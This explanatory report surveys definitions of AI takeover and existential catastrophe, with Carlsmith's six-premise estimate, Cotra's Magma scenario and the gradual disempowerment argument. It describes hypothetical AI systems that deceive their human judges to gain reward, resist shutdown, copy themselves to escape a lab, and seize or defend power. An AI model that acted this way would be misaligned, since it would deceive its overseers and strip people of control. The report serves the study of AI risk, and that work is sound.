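# How AI takeover and existential catastrophe are defined

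## The two claims: AI gains control, and the result is a catastrophe

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain effectively all decisive power over the world and humans lose it. Much of the discussion comes from the study of existential risk, which deals with events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Many writers in that field think a takeover would be such an event. Their view combines a claim about who controls the world with a claim about how good or bad the result is. A person can accept the first claim and reject the second.

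Suppose AI systems run the world. They set budgets, command armies, operate power grids and decide which laws stand, and no human or group of humans can overrule them. Eight billion people live comfortably under them, with enough to eat, good doctors and plenty of free time. Is this a takeover, a catastrophe, both or neither?

The question about control is the easier one. The AI systems hold decisive power, so this is a takeover in the most basic sense, however well people live. Some writers would first ask whether the systems seized that power or people handed it to them, which the case leaves open.

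The case settles much less about the outcome than it seems to. Everybody is alive and well fed, but the description doesn't cover their grandchildren, or what people might have made of the future if they had kept control of it. Someone who judges a society by its members' welfare could call this one a success, while someone who thinks self-government is a large part of a good human life could call it a disaster, even if they agreed on every fact about how it works.

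The physicist Max Tegmark imagined a range of such worlds in the book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve of them. "Benevolent Dictator" is close to the case above: everybody knows that the AI runs society, and most people think this is good. In "Zookeeper", an omnipotent AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate. In "Conquerors", the AI decides that humans are a threat or a nuisance and gets rid of them. So when an AI is in control, the outcome for humans can be anything from contentment to extinction. Tegmark also describes a catastrophe without a takeover, "Self-destruction", in which humanity drives itself extinct, for example through nuclear war, before anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything).

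Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict" describes much the same situation. Supercomputers called the Machines manage the world economy and, as Deseret News (2026) retells it, have ended shortages, famine and even unemployment. They also work quietly against the people and companies that threaten them. According to LitCharts' study guide *The Evitable Conflict*, the politician Stephen Byerley then wonders whether mankind has lost its say in its future. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, replies that people never had much say, because they were always subject to economic and social forces they didn't understand. She adds that it may be good for the Machines to be in control, because they are looking out for people. Much of her answer to Byerley's worry about control is about the outcome.

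Fiction writers wrote about machines taking over long before researchers did. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", is about manufactured workers who revolt. In 1951, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) was an early scholarly work to use the term "take-over". Its scenarios include a human mind, copied onto a computer, that outgrows everyone else, and a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out faulty goals. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a section titled "An AI takeover scenario". Bostrom had warned in 2002 that people may overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories.

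### The argument in three steps

The argument that joins control to catastrophe runs as follows:

1. AI systems gain control.
2. People cannot regain it.
3. The result is a catastrophe.

Whether AI systems have gained control depends partly on how control is defined. A definition has to specify what the systems must hold, such as money, armies or the final say on laws, and whether humans must lose what the systems gain. The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that most of the discussion tries to show that AI systems might seize vast amounts of power, and that it takes a further argument to show that humans would then lose theirs. Once the definition is fixed, the remaining question is a factual one about future technology, and Bales thinks philosophers are often badly placed to answer it.

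Whether people could regain control is an empirical question that depends on things like who operates the factories and data centres, how soon people notice the problem and how well they coordinate. Saying that people "cannot" regain control also needs some care, because they might be able to in principle but be unwilling to take the steps required. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, mentions a system with so many backup copies that people could only remove them all by some extreme measure, like shutting down the internet or destroying every computer.

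Whether the result is a catastrophe is a value judgement. It depends partly on facts, such as how many people survive and how they live, but facts alone don't determine what those lives are worth compared with the ones people might otherwise have had. Carlsmith therefore makes this step a separate premise from those about power.

The separation matters for anyone who puts numbers on the risk. The probability of a catastrophe by this route is a product:

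P(control) × P(not regained, given control) × P(catastrophe, given control that people do not regain)

Suppose two forecasters both give a 20% chance that AI systems gain control and a 50% chance that people then fail to regain it, which makes a 10% chance of lasting AI rule. One is 90% sure that lasting AI rule would be a catastrophe, and the other is only 20% sure. They will report a 9% and a 2% chance of such a catastrophe, and a reader who sees only those figures could easily conclude that they disagree about the technology.

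### Agents, misalignment and power

An AI agent here means a system that makes and carries out plans to achieve an objective, using a model of how the world works. Carlsmith calls this agentic planning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, qualifies because it uses a model of the game to choose moves that lead to a win. A thermostat does not qualify, and neither does a program that writes a business plan on request, unless it does so to achieve an objective of its own.

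Carlsmith is concerned about agents that also have what he calls strategic awareness. These agents can use their models of the world to work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if they had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning them off. AlphaGo poses no threat because it models only the game of Go.

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. If a system is trying to make money on the stock market, as its designers wanted, and buys a share that then falls, it has made a mistake but is not misaligned. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and a lack of skill to an employee giving a bad presentation.

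Many forms of misalignment would cause harm without threatening human control of the world. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends electricity only to town A, though its designers meant it to supply town B as well. Town B suffers, but the system does not hack into other computers to get better at favouring town A, and it does not resist the engineers who come to take it off the grid.

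Power, for both Carlsmith and Bales, is roughly whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives". Money is power in this sense, and so is control over computers or energy supplies. It is a short step from there to the idea known as instrumental convergence, which is that agents with very different final aims have reason to want many of the same means. One agent might aim to cure malaria and another to fill a warehouse with paperclips. Both will do better with more money and more computers, and neither will get far if somebody switches it off. Carlsmith takes a list of such shared means from Bostrom:

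- staying in existence
- keeping one's present goals
- becoming more intelligent
- developing technology
- acquiring resources

None of them requires malice towards people, or a liking for power as such.

An experiment at OpenAI shows the mechanism on a small scale. Researchers trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. They rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, but gave neither team any reward for touching the objects. The hiders learned to shut the seekers out of their room with blocks. The seekers then learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside with them. Carlsmith, who recounts the experiment, cautions that the environment is very simple, that it is unclear how far the players planned anything, and that the trainers were not trying to discourage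 the behaviour, though developers of a powerful agent presumably would.

That is one reason Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, which could be false of the systems people actually build. Training might produce agents that never consider plans for gaining power, even where such plans would work. Others object that plenty of intelligent humans don't seek much power. Carlsmith answers that this has a lot to do with their circumstances. Few people find it worth devoting their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that natural selection gave humans their drive for dominance and that an AI need not share it. That seems right, but a paperclip-making agent would have a reason to acquire resources even without that drive, because they would be useful for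 making paperclips. Bales takes the possibility seriously but guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

If the claim does hold, an agent has the same reason to keep control as it had to gain it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, as Carlsmith says, but it is not *trying* to avoid being cleaned up, whereas a power-seeking agent would work against the people who wanted to stop it. People who lose control are therefore less likely to get it back. The claim gives much less support to the idea that the result would be bad. An agent whose aim was human comfort would also have a reason to take charge, unless its objectives ruled that out, and the outcome might be much like the case of the eight billion comfortable people.

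### What Bostrom and Ord mean by an existential catastrophe

The "catastrophe" in the argument is usually an existential catastrophe, a technical term. In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2012, published in a journal in 2013) redefined it as a risk that threatens "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or "the permanent and ...". Bostrom's 2014 book similarly defines it as a risk that threatens to cause extinction or otherwise to "permanently and drastically destroy" that life's "potential for future desirable development".

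In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction.

Extinction satisfies all of these definitions, as do other outcomes. It is one of four classes in Bostrom's 2012 classification. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. In the third, flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In the fourth, subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects, but later events permanently ruin them. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) instead lists extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia.

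Some people equate existential catastrophe with extinction. An argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, explains existential catastrophe as the extinction of human civilization, which leaves out half of Bostrom's definition. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Existential catastrophe* warns against this confusion because humanity could survive indefinitely and still fall short of its potential. The difference matters in practice for AI takeover, since Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence twice in 2002, once among the disasters that kill everyone and once among the futures that realise only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable.

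"Humanity" can also mean more than the human species. Bostrom uses it for Earth-originating intelligent life in general, because a species that had changed itself beyond recognition need not have suffered a catastrophe. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes a passage in which Ord wants the word to include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to. AI systems built on Earth are arguably Earth-originating intelligent life, so a world in which machines had replaced all humans might not count as extinction on Bostrom's wording. However, he classifies a world where machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence as flawed realization.

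The classification matters because, as Bostrom says, extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while the criteria for the other two classes depend on what is valuable. He adds that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition, since one might, for instance, prevent a worse one. So a takeover could fit the definition without being bad, although in most cases fitting the definition is a good sign that it would be.

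Whether an AI takeover is an existential catastrophe depends largely on whether the harm is permanent. Bostrom's 2002 paper counts a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade as extremely horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. By the same reasoning, ten years of AI rule that people then ended would not be an existential catastrophe, however badly the machines had governed, unless the damage was permanent.

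If the arrangement is permanent for the eight billion comfortable people, their world does not seem to fit Ord's description of an unrecoverable dystopia, which has "little or no value". It could still be a flawed realization in Bostrom's sense, because he counts a future as dismally flawed if it realises only a small part of the value that was otherwise available. Applying his test requires knowing what people could have achieved had they stayed in charge, how much of that the AI systems will allow or bring about themselves, and how much of its value depends on humans making the choices. Writers disagree especially about the last point, and also about what "potential" means.

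## Takeover defined as AI systems seizing power

Many definitions of AI takeover describe something like a coup, in which AI systems act to get power, succeed, and leave humans without it. Bales, for instance, uses the term for cases where AI systems seize power in a way that leads to human disempowerment, meaning that humans lose the ability to shape what happens to them or to civilisation. The definitions differ over how many AI systems take part, whether they use force, whether anybody wanted them to take power, and how long the result lasts. These differences can change the probability that a forecaster reports by a factor of two or more.

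### From world domination to an uprising

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives an early and demanding version of this definition. An AI has what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage if it has "a level of technological and other advantages" large enough for "complete world domination". Such an AI could then form a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world with a single decision-maker at the top.

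An AI takes over when it uses a decisive strategic advantage to become a singleton. Neither term means takeover by itself, because an AI could have the advantage and never use it, and a singleton could be a human world government.

How much it takes to dominate the world depends on who else is in it. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may require much more than destroying it. Suppose an AI releases a pathogen that kills everyone, then stops working a month later because nobody is left to run the power stations. A definition based on domination misses this case because the AI could never have ruled the world.

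In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith argues that the classic analyses also rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI has little to lose by trying, but one that might fail has to compare the attempt with what it could get by behaving well, which makes its choice much harder to predict.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked in 2022 whether AI systems could defeat all of humanity combined if something pointed them at that goal. By "defeat" he meant killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He explicitly excluded subtly manipulating people or leaving them less informed. His definition requires more violence than Bostrom's, but much less intelligence. Karnofsky's example is an AI about as capable as a human who works remotely. Training it would take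 so much computing power that its owner could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year, a workforce equal to perhaps 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the copies coordinated against humanity, they might win through numbers and resources, even if none of them was much cleverer than a skilled person.

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), describes takeover as "a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems", which allows for a takeover without violence. In Cotra's scenario, a company called Magma trains a model, Alex, on many kinds of task and rewards it according to human judgements of its work. Because the judges make mistakes, Alex sometimes gets higher rewards by deceiving them than by being honest, and it learns to look safe. Magma then puts many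 copies of Alex to work on research, and the world soon changes faster than people can follow. Alex, which had done best by mostly giving its judges what they wanted, now does best by taking control of its own rewards and defending that control, if necessary by eliminating the people who might take it back. If Magma catches an early attempt and penalises it, Alex may just learn to be more patient.

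Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not under three assumptions: companies race to build the most powerful models they can, their training method keeps working as the models grow, and they take only basic precautions against a takeover. She chose the first and third to see what would happen if nobody made a special effort, and doesn't claim they are true, so "more likely than not" isn't her forecast for the actual world.

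In 2023 Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, described AI takeover as an outcome in which AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build systems that share human values or care a lot about helping. This description doesn't require an uprising or any other kind of attack. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), he used "takeover" as shorthand for "total human disempowerment".

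Christiano's talk describes a world where AI systems already run factories, data centres and most investment firms, write most of the code, and would fight any war. Very few humans understand the most important domains, and mostly other AI systems detect bad behaviour by AI. Christiano thinks that if all these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would quite likely succeed. He says AI systems acting together could also take over in his optimistic futures, but that people in those futures waited to reach that point until they had good reason to be confident the systems would not try.

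Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025) defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power of Earth-originating civilisation. The AIs count as misaligned only if they go egregiously against their developer's intentions and no other group of humans controls them. The definition excludes cases where the AIs got their power by paying or trading with humans and largely kept their side of the deals. It also excludes cases where digital post-humans, such as emulated human minds, hold an appreciable share of the power.

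Because of the clause about trade, AI systems could end up with everything and still not have taken over on Greenblatt's definition. They could, for example, buy the world's mines, farmland and power stations at prices that the owners gladly accept, and pay in full. If they instead promised to supply the former owners with food for life and stopped deliveries once the last sale had gone through, they probably would have taken over.

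### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 definition comes with the most extensive argument. He defines takeover as AI systems seeking power in ways their designers did not intend, and thereby permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity. He argues for this outcome from premises about what will happen by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers, or their children, can expect to live to see whether the claims come true.

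The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Such a system has advanced capability, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, or military and political strategy. It is also capable of agentic planning, and its strategic awareness lets it understand what power would do for it.

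Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar for what counts as an APS system. Many smaller systems working together can qualify, and an APS system need not match humans at everything, let alone be superintelligent. He concedes that some APS systems might not be very threatening, even in large numbers. The low bar affects the probabilities people assign to the argument's premises, because it makes the first premise easier to satisfy and the later ones harder.

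Each of his probabilities is conditional on the premises above it, so they multiply:

| | Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
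| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, say with more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In one line, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%.

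His main doubt about the second premise is that planning and strategic awareness may be less useful than they seem. Collections of specialised programs might do the same work without either.

He finds the third premise harder to judge. He expects it would be very difficult to build an APS system that never sought power in an unintended way under any physically possible circumstances. But developers only need a system that behaves well in the circumstances it will actually encounter, and they can influence those. Tests would probably expose many bad systems, and fear of lawsuits or regulation would discourage people from deploying doubtful ones. Still, a system might pretend to be better behaved than it is, or be so profitable that somebody deploys it despite the risk.

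The $1 trillion in the fourth premise is in 2021 dollars and covers the damage from all such systems together. For comparison, Carlsmith gives costs of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States. He doubts that the damage will reach this level, partly because smaller incidents would probably come first and people would have strong reasons to respond to them.

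The step from the fourth premise to the fifth is from a very expensive disaster to a permanent loss of power by almost everyone. Carlsmith gives this step a 40% probability, which leaves a 60% chance that people stop the power-seeking before that, a process he calls correction.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities in order gives a 13.5% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment, and a 5.1% chance of an existential catastrophe. Two forecasters who agreed with every number in the table would still give probabilities of "takeover" that differed by a factor of 2.5 if one used the word for the disaster and the other for permanent disempowerment. The sixth premise, the value judgement that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, lowers the probability only from 5.4% to 5.1%.

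Carlsmith has little confidence in his 5% estimate. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

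He also worried that the argument's form might bias the result, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the product. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is weak reassurance, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to the longer version.

In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change gives no new figures for the separate premises. If he had become certain of the first premise, with the others unchanged, the product would have risen only to about 8%, so earlier arrival of powerful AI can't explain the whole revision. He must also have become more pessimistic about a later premise, or about routes to catastrophe that the premises don't cover.

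*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that if any undesirable goal counts as misalignment, a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would already be misaligned. People could plausibly deploy many such systems, but it would be quite surprising if they all tried to disempower humanity. The argument therefore needs a much stronger kind of misalignment and a reason to expect it. This seems a fair demand, and Carlsmith partly meets it by stating his premises in terms of power-seeking, which excludes systems that merely overvalue green tea. But he expects power-seeking largely because of instrumental convergence, and how far that idea holds for small flaws in an agent's goals is still an open question.

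The philosopher Leonard Dung published a similar argument in 2025, with four premises and a deadline of 2100. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises him as arguing that misaligned AI will *try* to disempower humanity, because this would help with a wide range of objectives. This is closer to a coup than anything Carlsmith requires. His fifth premise can hold without any AI system aiming to disempower humanity, as long as the systems seek power for themselves and the combined effect is that humanity loses it.

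### Why many AIs and slow progress would be enough

Because the effects can add up, Carlsmith's definition doesn't require a single dominant AI. He thinks humans could lose all their power in either a unipolar outcome, where one system dominates, or a multipolar one, where many systems of similar strength do. He compares our position with that of chimpanzees. No single human or institution rules the world, and humans compete with one another, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens. He thinks humans would be in a weak position if basically all of the most capable APS systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and also drove most scientific, technological and economic growth. Neither condition requires the systems to cooperate.

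A world with many AIs has some advantages for humans. Rival misaligned systems might obstruct each other, and people could use well-behaved systems to monitor the others. Whether an attempt to gain power succeeds depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's ability, and Carlsmith expects the opposition to be much stronger than it was in 2021.

Carlsmith also thinks the risk of takeover could be serious without any kind of "take-off", the sudden jump in capability that people tend to assume a takeover needs. He distinguishes several meanings of the term, all of which he thinks matter: fast progress, progress that breaks with past trends (whether or not it is fast in absolute terms), one actor getting far ahead of the rest, AI speeding up AI research until progress explodes, and one particular system causing such an explosion by repeatedly improving itself.

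His reason is that the underlying problems could persist at any speed of AI progress. If trainers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. A company that knows its systems are risky may go on using them because its competitors do. A system with long-term aims may behave well for years after deployment, until it has a good enough chance of success. A rapid jump in AI progress would make matters worse, mainly because people would have less time to learn from failures and a lead of a few months would matter much more.

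By 2025, Carlsmith had grown uneasy with the word "takeover" because it suggests one coordinated effort. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he prefers "loss of control". He says that an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown or acquiring resources without permission. By his definition, humanity has lost control if rogue AIs end up as the dominant actors on the planet and humans are "sidelined, or dead". AIs with different aims could go rogue separately, and could keep fighting and trading with each other afterwards.

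In his earlier notes, also called *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith counts an AI as taking over even if it needs human help. But if some of those humans end up with a meaningful share of the power to steer the future, and with their own values roughly intact, he would not call it a full AI takeover, though it might be very bad for everyone else.

### Six cases

Most of these definitions were not written with borderline cases in mind, so some of the verdicts below involve interpretation. "Benign" describes AI systems that share human values or care a lot about helping people.

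| Case | Bostrom | Karnofsky | Cotra | Christiano | Greenblatt | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs kill everyone | If one AI then dominates | Yes | Yes | If AIs then govern | If misaligned AIs then hold power | If unintended |
| AIs rule and humans live well | If one AI rules | Only if AIs contain people by force | If they staged a coup | Unless benign | If misaligned AIs seized power | If unintended and permanent |
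| AIs gain control through trades they honour | If one AI ends up on top | No | No | Unless benign | No | Perhaps |
| Humans seize power with obedient AIs | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Humans knowingly hand over power | If one AI receives it | No | No | Unless benign | No | No |
| Many rival AIs leave humans out | No | Only by force | If by uprising or coup | Unless benign | If misaligned AIs seized power | If unintended and permanent |

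The authors come closest to agreement on the first row, where everyone dies. They also agree that humans seizing power with obedient AIs is not an AI takeover, though other writers worry about that case just as much. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, and so no longer need human supporters to stage a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "human takeover" as a separate danger from AI takeover. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, groups the two together. In a passage reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), it names "any kind of global takeover" among the worst catastrophes, whether by AIs whose goals run contrary to humanity's or by humans who use AI to seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic's own employees.

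The definitions treat force differently, as the row on trade shows. Karnofsky requires it, and Cotra requires at least a coup. Christiano doesn't specify how the AIs came to govern. Carlsmith's position is hard to classify. In 2021 he wrote that a power-seeking system might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. Power gained that way would count as takeover as long as nobody had intended the system to gain it that way. His 2025 essay excludes power that people transfer voluntarily, without manipulation or coercion.

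The obvious reason to exclude honoured trades is that everyone who made a deal got what they bargained for. But each seller agreed only to their own sale. Possibly nobody agreed to a world in which AI systems own everything, and the sellers' grandchildren had no say. Whether fair deals with individuals add up to a fair transfer of power from humanity is a question in political philosophy, and Greenblatt settles it by stipulation in this clause.

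Another difficulty is that somebody might want the AI to take over. Suppose a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world, and the AI sets about doing so. Carlsmith says the AI has not gone rogue, because it is doing what its designers intended, even though it behaves exactly as a rogue AI might. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss such deliberate attempts under AI takeover, and mention ChaosGPT, a program that people set up to be malicious soon after the release of the language model GPT-4.

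Carlsmith counts power-seeking as "unintended" even when a developer thinks an AI will probably seek power and deploys it anyway, though he admits that this choice isn't particularly principled. His example of a dictator's AI general is easier to classify. The general has gone rogue if it refuses to hand back the army, but not if it invades a neighbour because the dictator wanted it to.

Some definitions treat misalignment as a separate condition from intent. Greenblatt measures it against what the developer wanted, while Christiano asks whether the AIs share human values or care a lot about helping. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes how some researchers who want to avoid takeover call a system misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". The cult's AI is misaligned by that standard, regardless of what the cult wanted.

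The opposite case is an AI that has excellent values but still takes over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, describes a "Sovereign" that wants exactly what people would want on ideal reflection and doesn't accept any human attempt to stop it. Bostrom's definition covers this AI, but Christiano's doesn't. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith treats it as a possible "benign takeover", and regards planning to rely on one as extremely risky and something like a last resort.

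Only Carlsmith's 2021 definition explicitly requires the loss of power to be permanent. If AI systems staged a coup and people overthrew them ten years later, the coup would count as a takeover under Cotra's definition but not under Carlsmith's. The permanence condition suits an argument about existential catastrophe, but it makes it hard to tell whether a takeover has happened, because even a year after a coup nobody could be certain that the loss of power was permanent.

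Scope is the vaguest condition. Greenblatt writes of "effectively all power" and Carlsmith of nearly all humans, but neither gives a figure. If rogue AIs controlled a third of the world's economy and one of its continents, Carlsmith would not call this a full loss of control, although the people on that continent might. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats human agency as a quantity between 0 and 1, reflecting people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. A scale suits the subject better than a yes-or-no test, but someone still has to decide how low the number must fall to count as a takeover and whose influence it should measure.

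### The case for a narrow definition, and its price

If a takeover requires AI systems to seize power against people's wishes, it is a recognisable event with an identifiable cause. Carlsmith calls the central cases "flagrant", meaning that the AIs use or threaten violence, openly break moral and legal norms, or manipulate people in plainly unacceptable ways, and that basically every human involved would see that something had gone horribly wrong. The cause is that the systems are doing things that neither their designers nor their users intended. Researchers can look for early signs, such as a model that lies about its abilities or tries to copy itself out of a laboratory, and can test whether a training method prevents such behaviour. A test for whether humanity in general is losing influence would be much harder to design.

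Carlsmith also thinks that writers on alignment have too often conflated two problems: how to stop AI systems from seeking power in ways nobody intended, and how to make sure things go well if people legitimately give AI systems power. Even a complete solution to the first would leave the second unsolved, and the second isn't mainly an engineering problem.

The narrow definition leaves out other routes to the same outcome. If AI systems make every important decision in 2100 and no human can change any of them, the AIs might have seized the armies. Or people might have handed them decisions one at a time, because the systems were faster or more reliable, until people could no longer take those decisions back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes this second route and notes that formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared, so there might still be parliaments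 and elections. Most of the definitions in the table count only the first route as a takeover. An accurate estimate of the probability of takeover under those definitions could therefore badly mislead someone who wants to know whether humans will still be in charge.

A takeover can also combine the two routes. Carlsmith places his scenarios on a spectrum, according to how much of their power the AIs seized and how much people had already given them. At one end, an AI that nobody uses for anything escapes from a secure laboratory and takes over from there. At the other end, people willingly put AI systems in charge of companies, courts, governments and armies, and the systems go rogue only afterwards, when nobody can stop them. The second scenario still counts as a takeover because of how it ends, even though people had willingly handed over nearly all of the power before the takeover began.

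## Losing power to AI without any seizure

Some researchers think that humans could permanently lose power even if no AI system tries to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for this. It describes how AI could replace people in the economy, culture and government one step at a time, with each step making sense to whoever takes it.

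Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, through actions such as voting, striking and boycotting companies. The other is that governments and economies need human work and cooperation, so one that treats people badly enough eventually weakens itself. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen a society that could do without people.

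In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to paying for labour. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. A café's customers can buy coffee mainly because somebody pays them to work.

AI could remove the need for human work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to do the rest, but AI might eventually do nearly all cognitive work, including any new kinds that the technology creates. Firms would have strong reasons to switch to AI. They can run as many copies of an AI system as their computers allow, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, which mostly don't apply to AI. Students may also stop training for jobs that they expect to disappear, which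 would leave firms with fewer skilled people to hire and more reason to automate.

Votes and consumer choices would then lose much of their force. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works because a company needs its customers' money. Elections rest partly on the same kind of leverage. A government that ignores voters today risks tax revolts, strikes and soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems do the work, pay the taxes and staff the police, the government risks much less. Parliament might still meet and pass laws, with AI systems drafting and interpreting them.

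A less familiar argument concerns culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limits how harmful an ideology can be and still survive. A cult that kills all its members, for example, has nobody left to recruit new ones. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and also talk to each other, an ideology could spread even if it harmed its human followers or had none.

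The state, the economy and culture may fail to keep each other in check, even if every AI system does exactly what its user asks. If AI leaves people without wages, for instance, the government could tax AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make people dependent on the state just when the state needs them less. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

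### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, or get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy, or because supplying food to humans is no longer profitable.

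The distinction between the two depends on influence as well as living standards. The paper also counts people as absolutely disempowered if they have no say in economic decisions at any level, and compares them with cattle "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". The eight billion comfortable people under AI rule described at the start of this report could fall into either category.

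People could lose influence even while their wages rise. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) presents a model fitted to the 27 EU countries in which automation raises output and wages while labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share is above the level that would maximise wages in all twelve industrialised economies it examines, so a technology that lowered the share could raise wages. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People could therefore have good reasons to welcome the early stages of automation.

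### A state that lives on AI revenue

A simplified version of the accounting in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* shows how a state could come to need its citizens less. Suppose a government taxes income from labour at 40% and income from capital at 20%, and ignore all other taxes. If *s* is the share of national income that goes to workers, the government collects this fraction of national income:

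R = 0.40 × s + 0.20 × (1 − s)

When workers receive 60% of national income, tax revenue (R) is 24% + 8% = 32% of national income, and workers pay three-quarters of it. If AI reduces workers' share of income to 10%, R falls to 4% + 18% = 22%, and workers pay less than a fifth of it.

The government will first notice a budget shortfall. It can close it by raising the tax on capital to about 31%, which brings revenue back to 32% of national income. Workers now pay one-eighth of that revenue, and AI companies pay most of the rest.

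This changes what the government gains by looking after people. If a better school adds £100,000 to a pupil's lifetime earnings, a treasury that taxes labour at 40% gets £40,000 back. If the pupil will never have a job, the treasury gets nothing back, and the education minister has to defend the school on other grounds. A general strike would once have threatened at least three-quarters of the government's revenue, and now directly threatens an eighth. But if the largest AI company says it may move its data centres abroad, the finance minister has to take it seriously.

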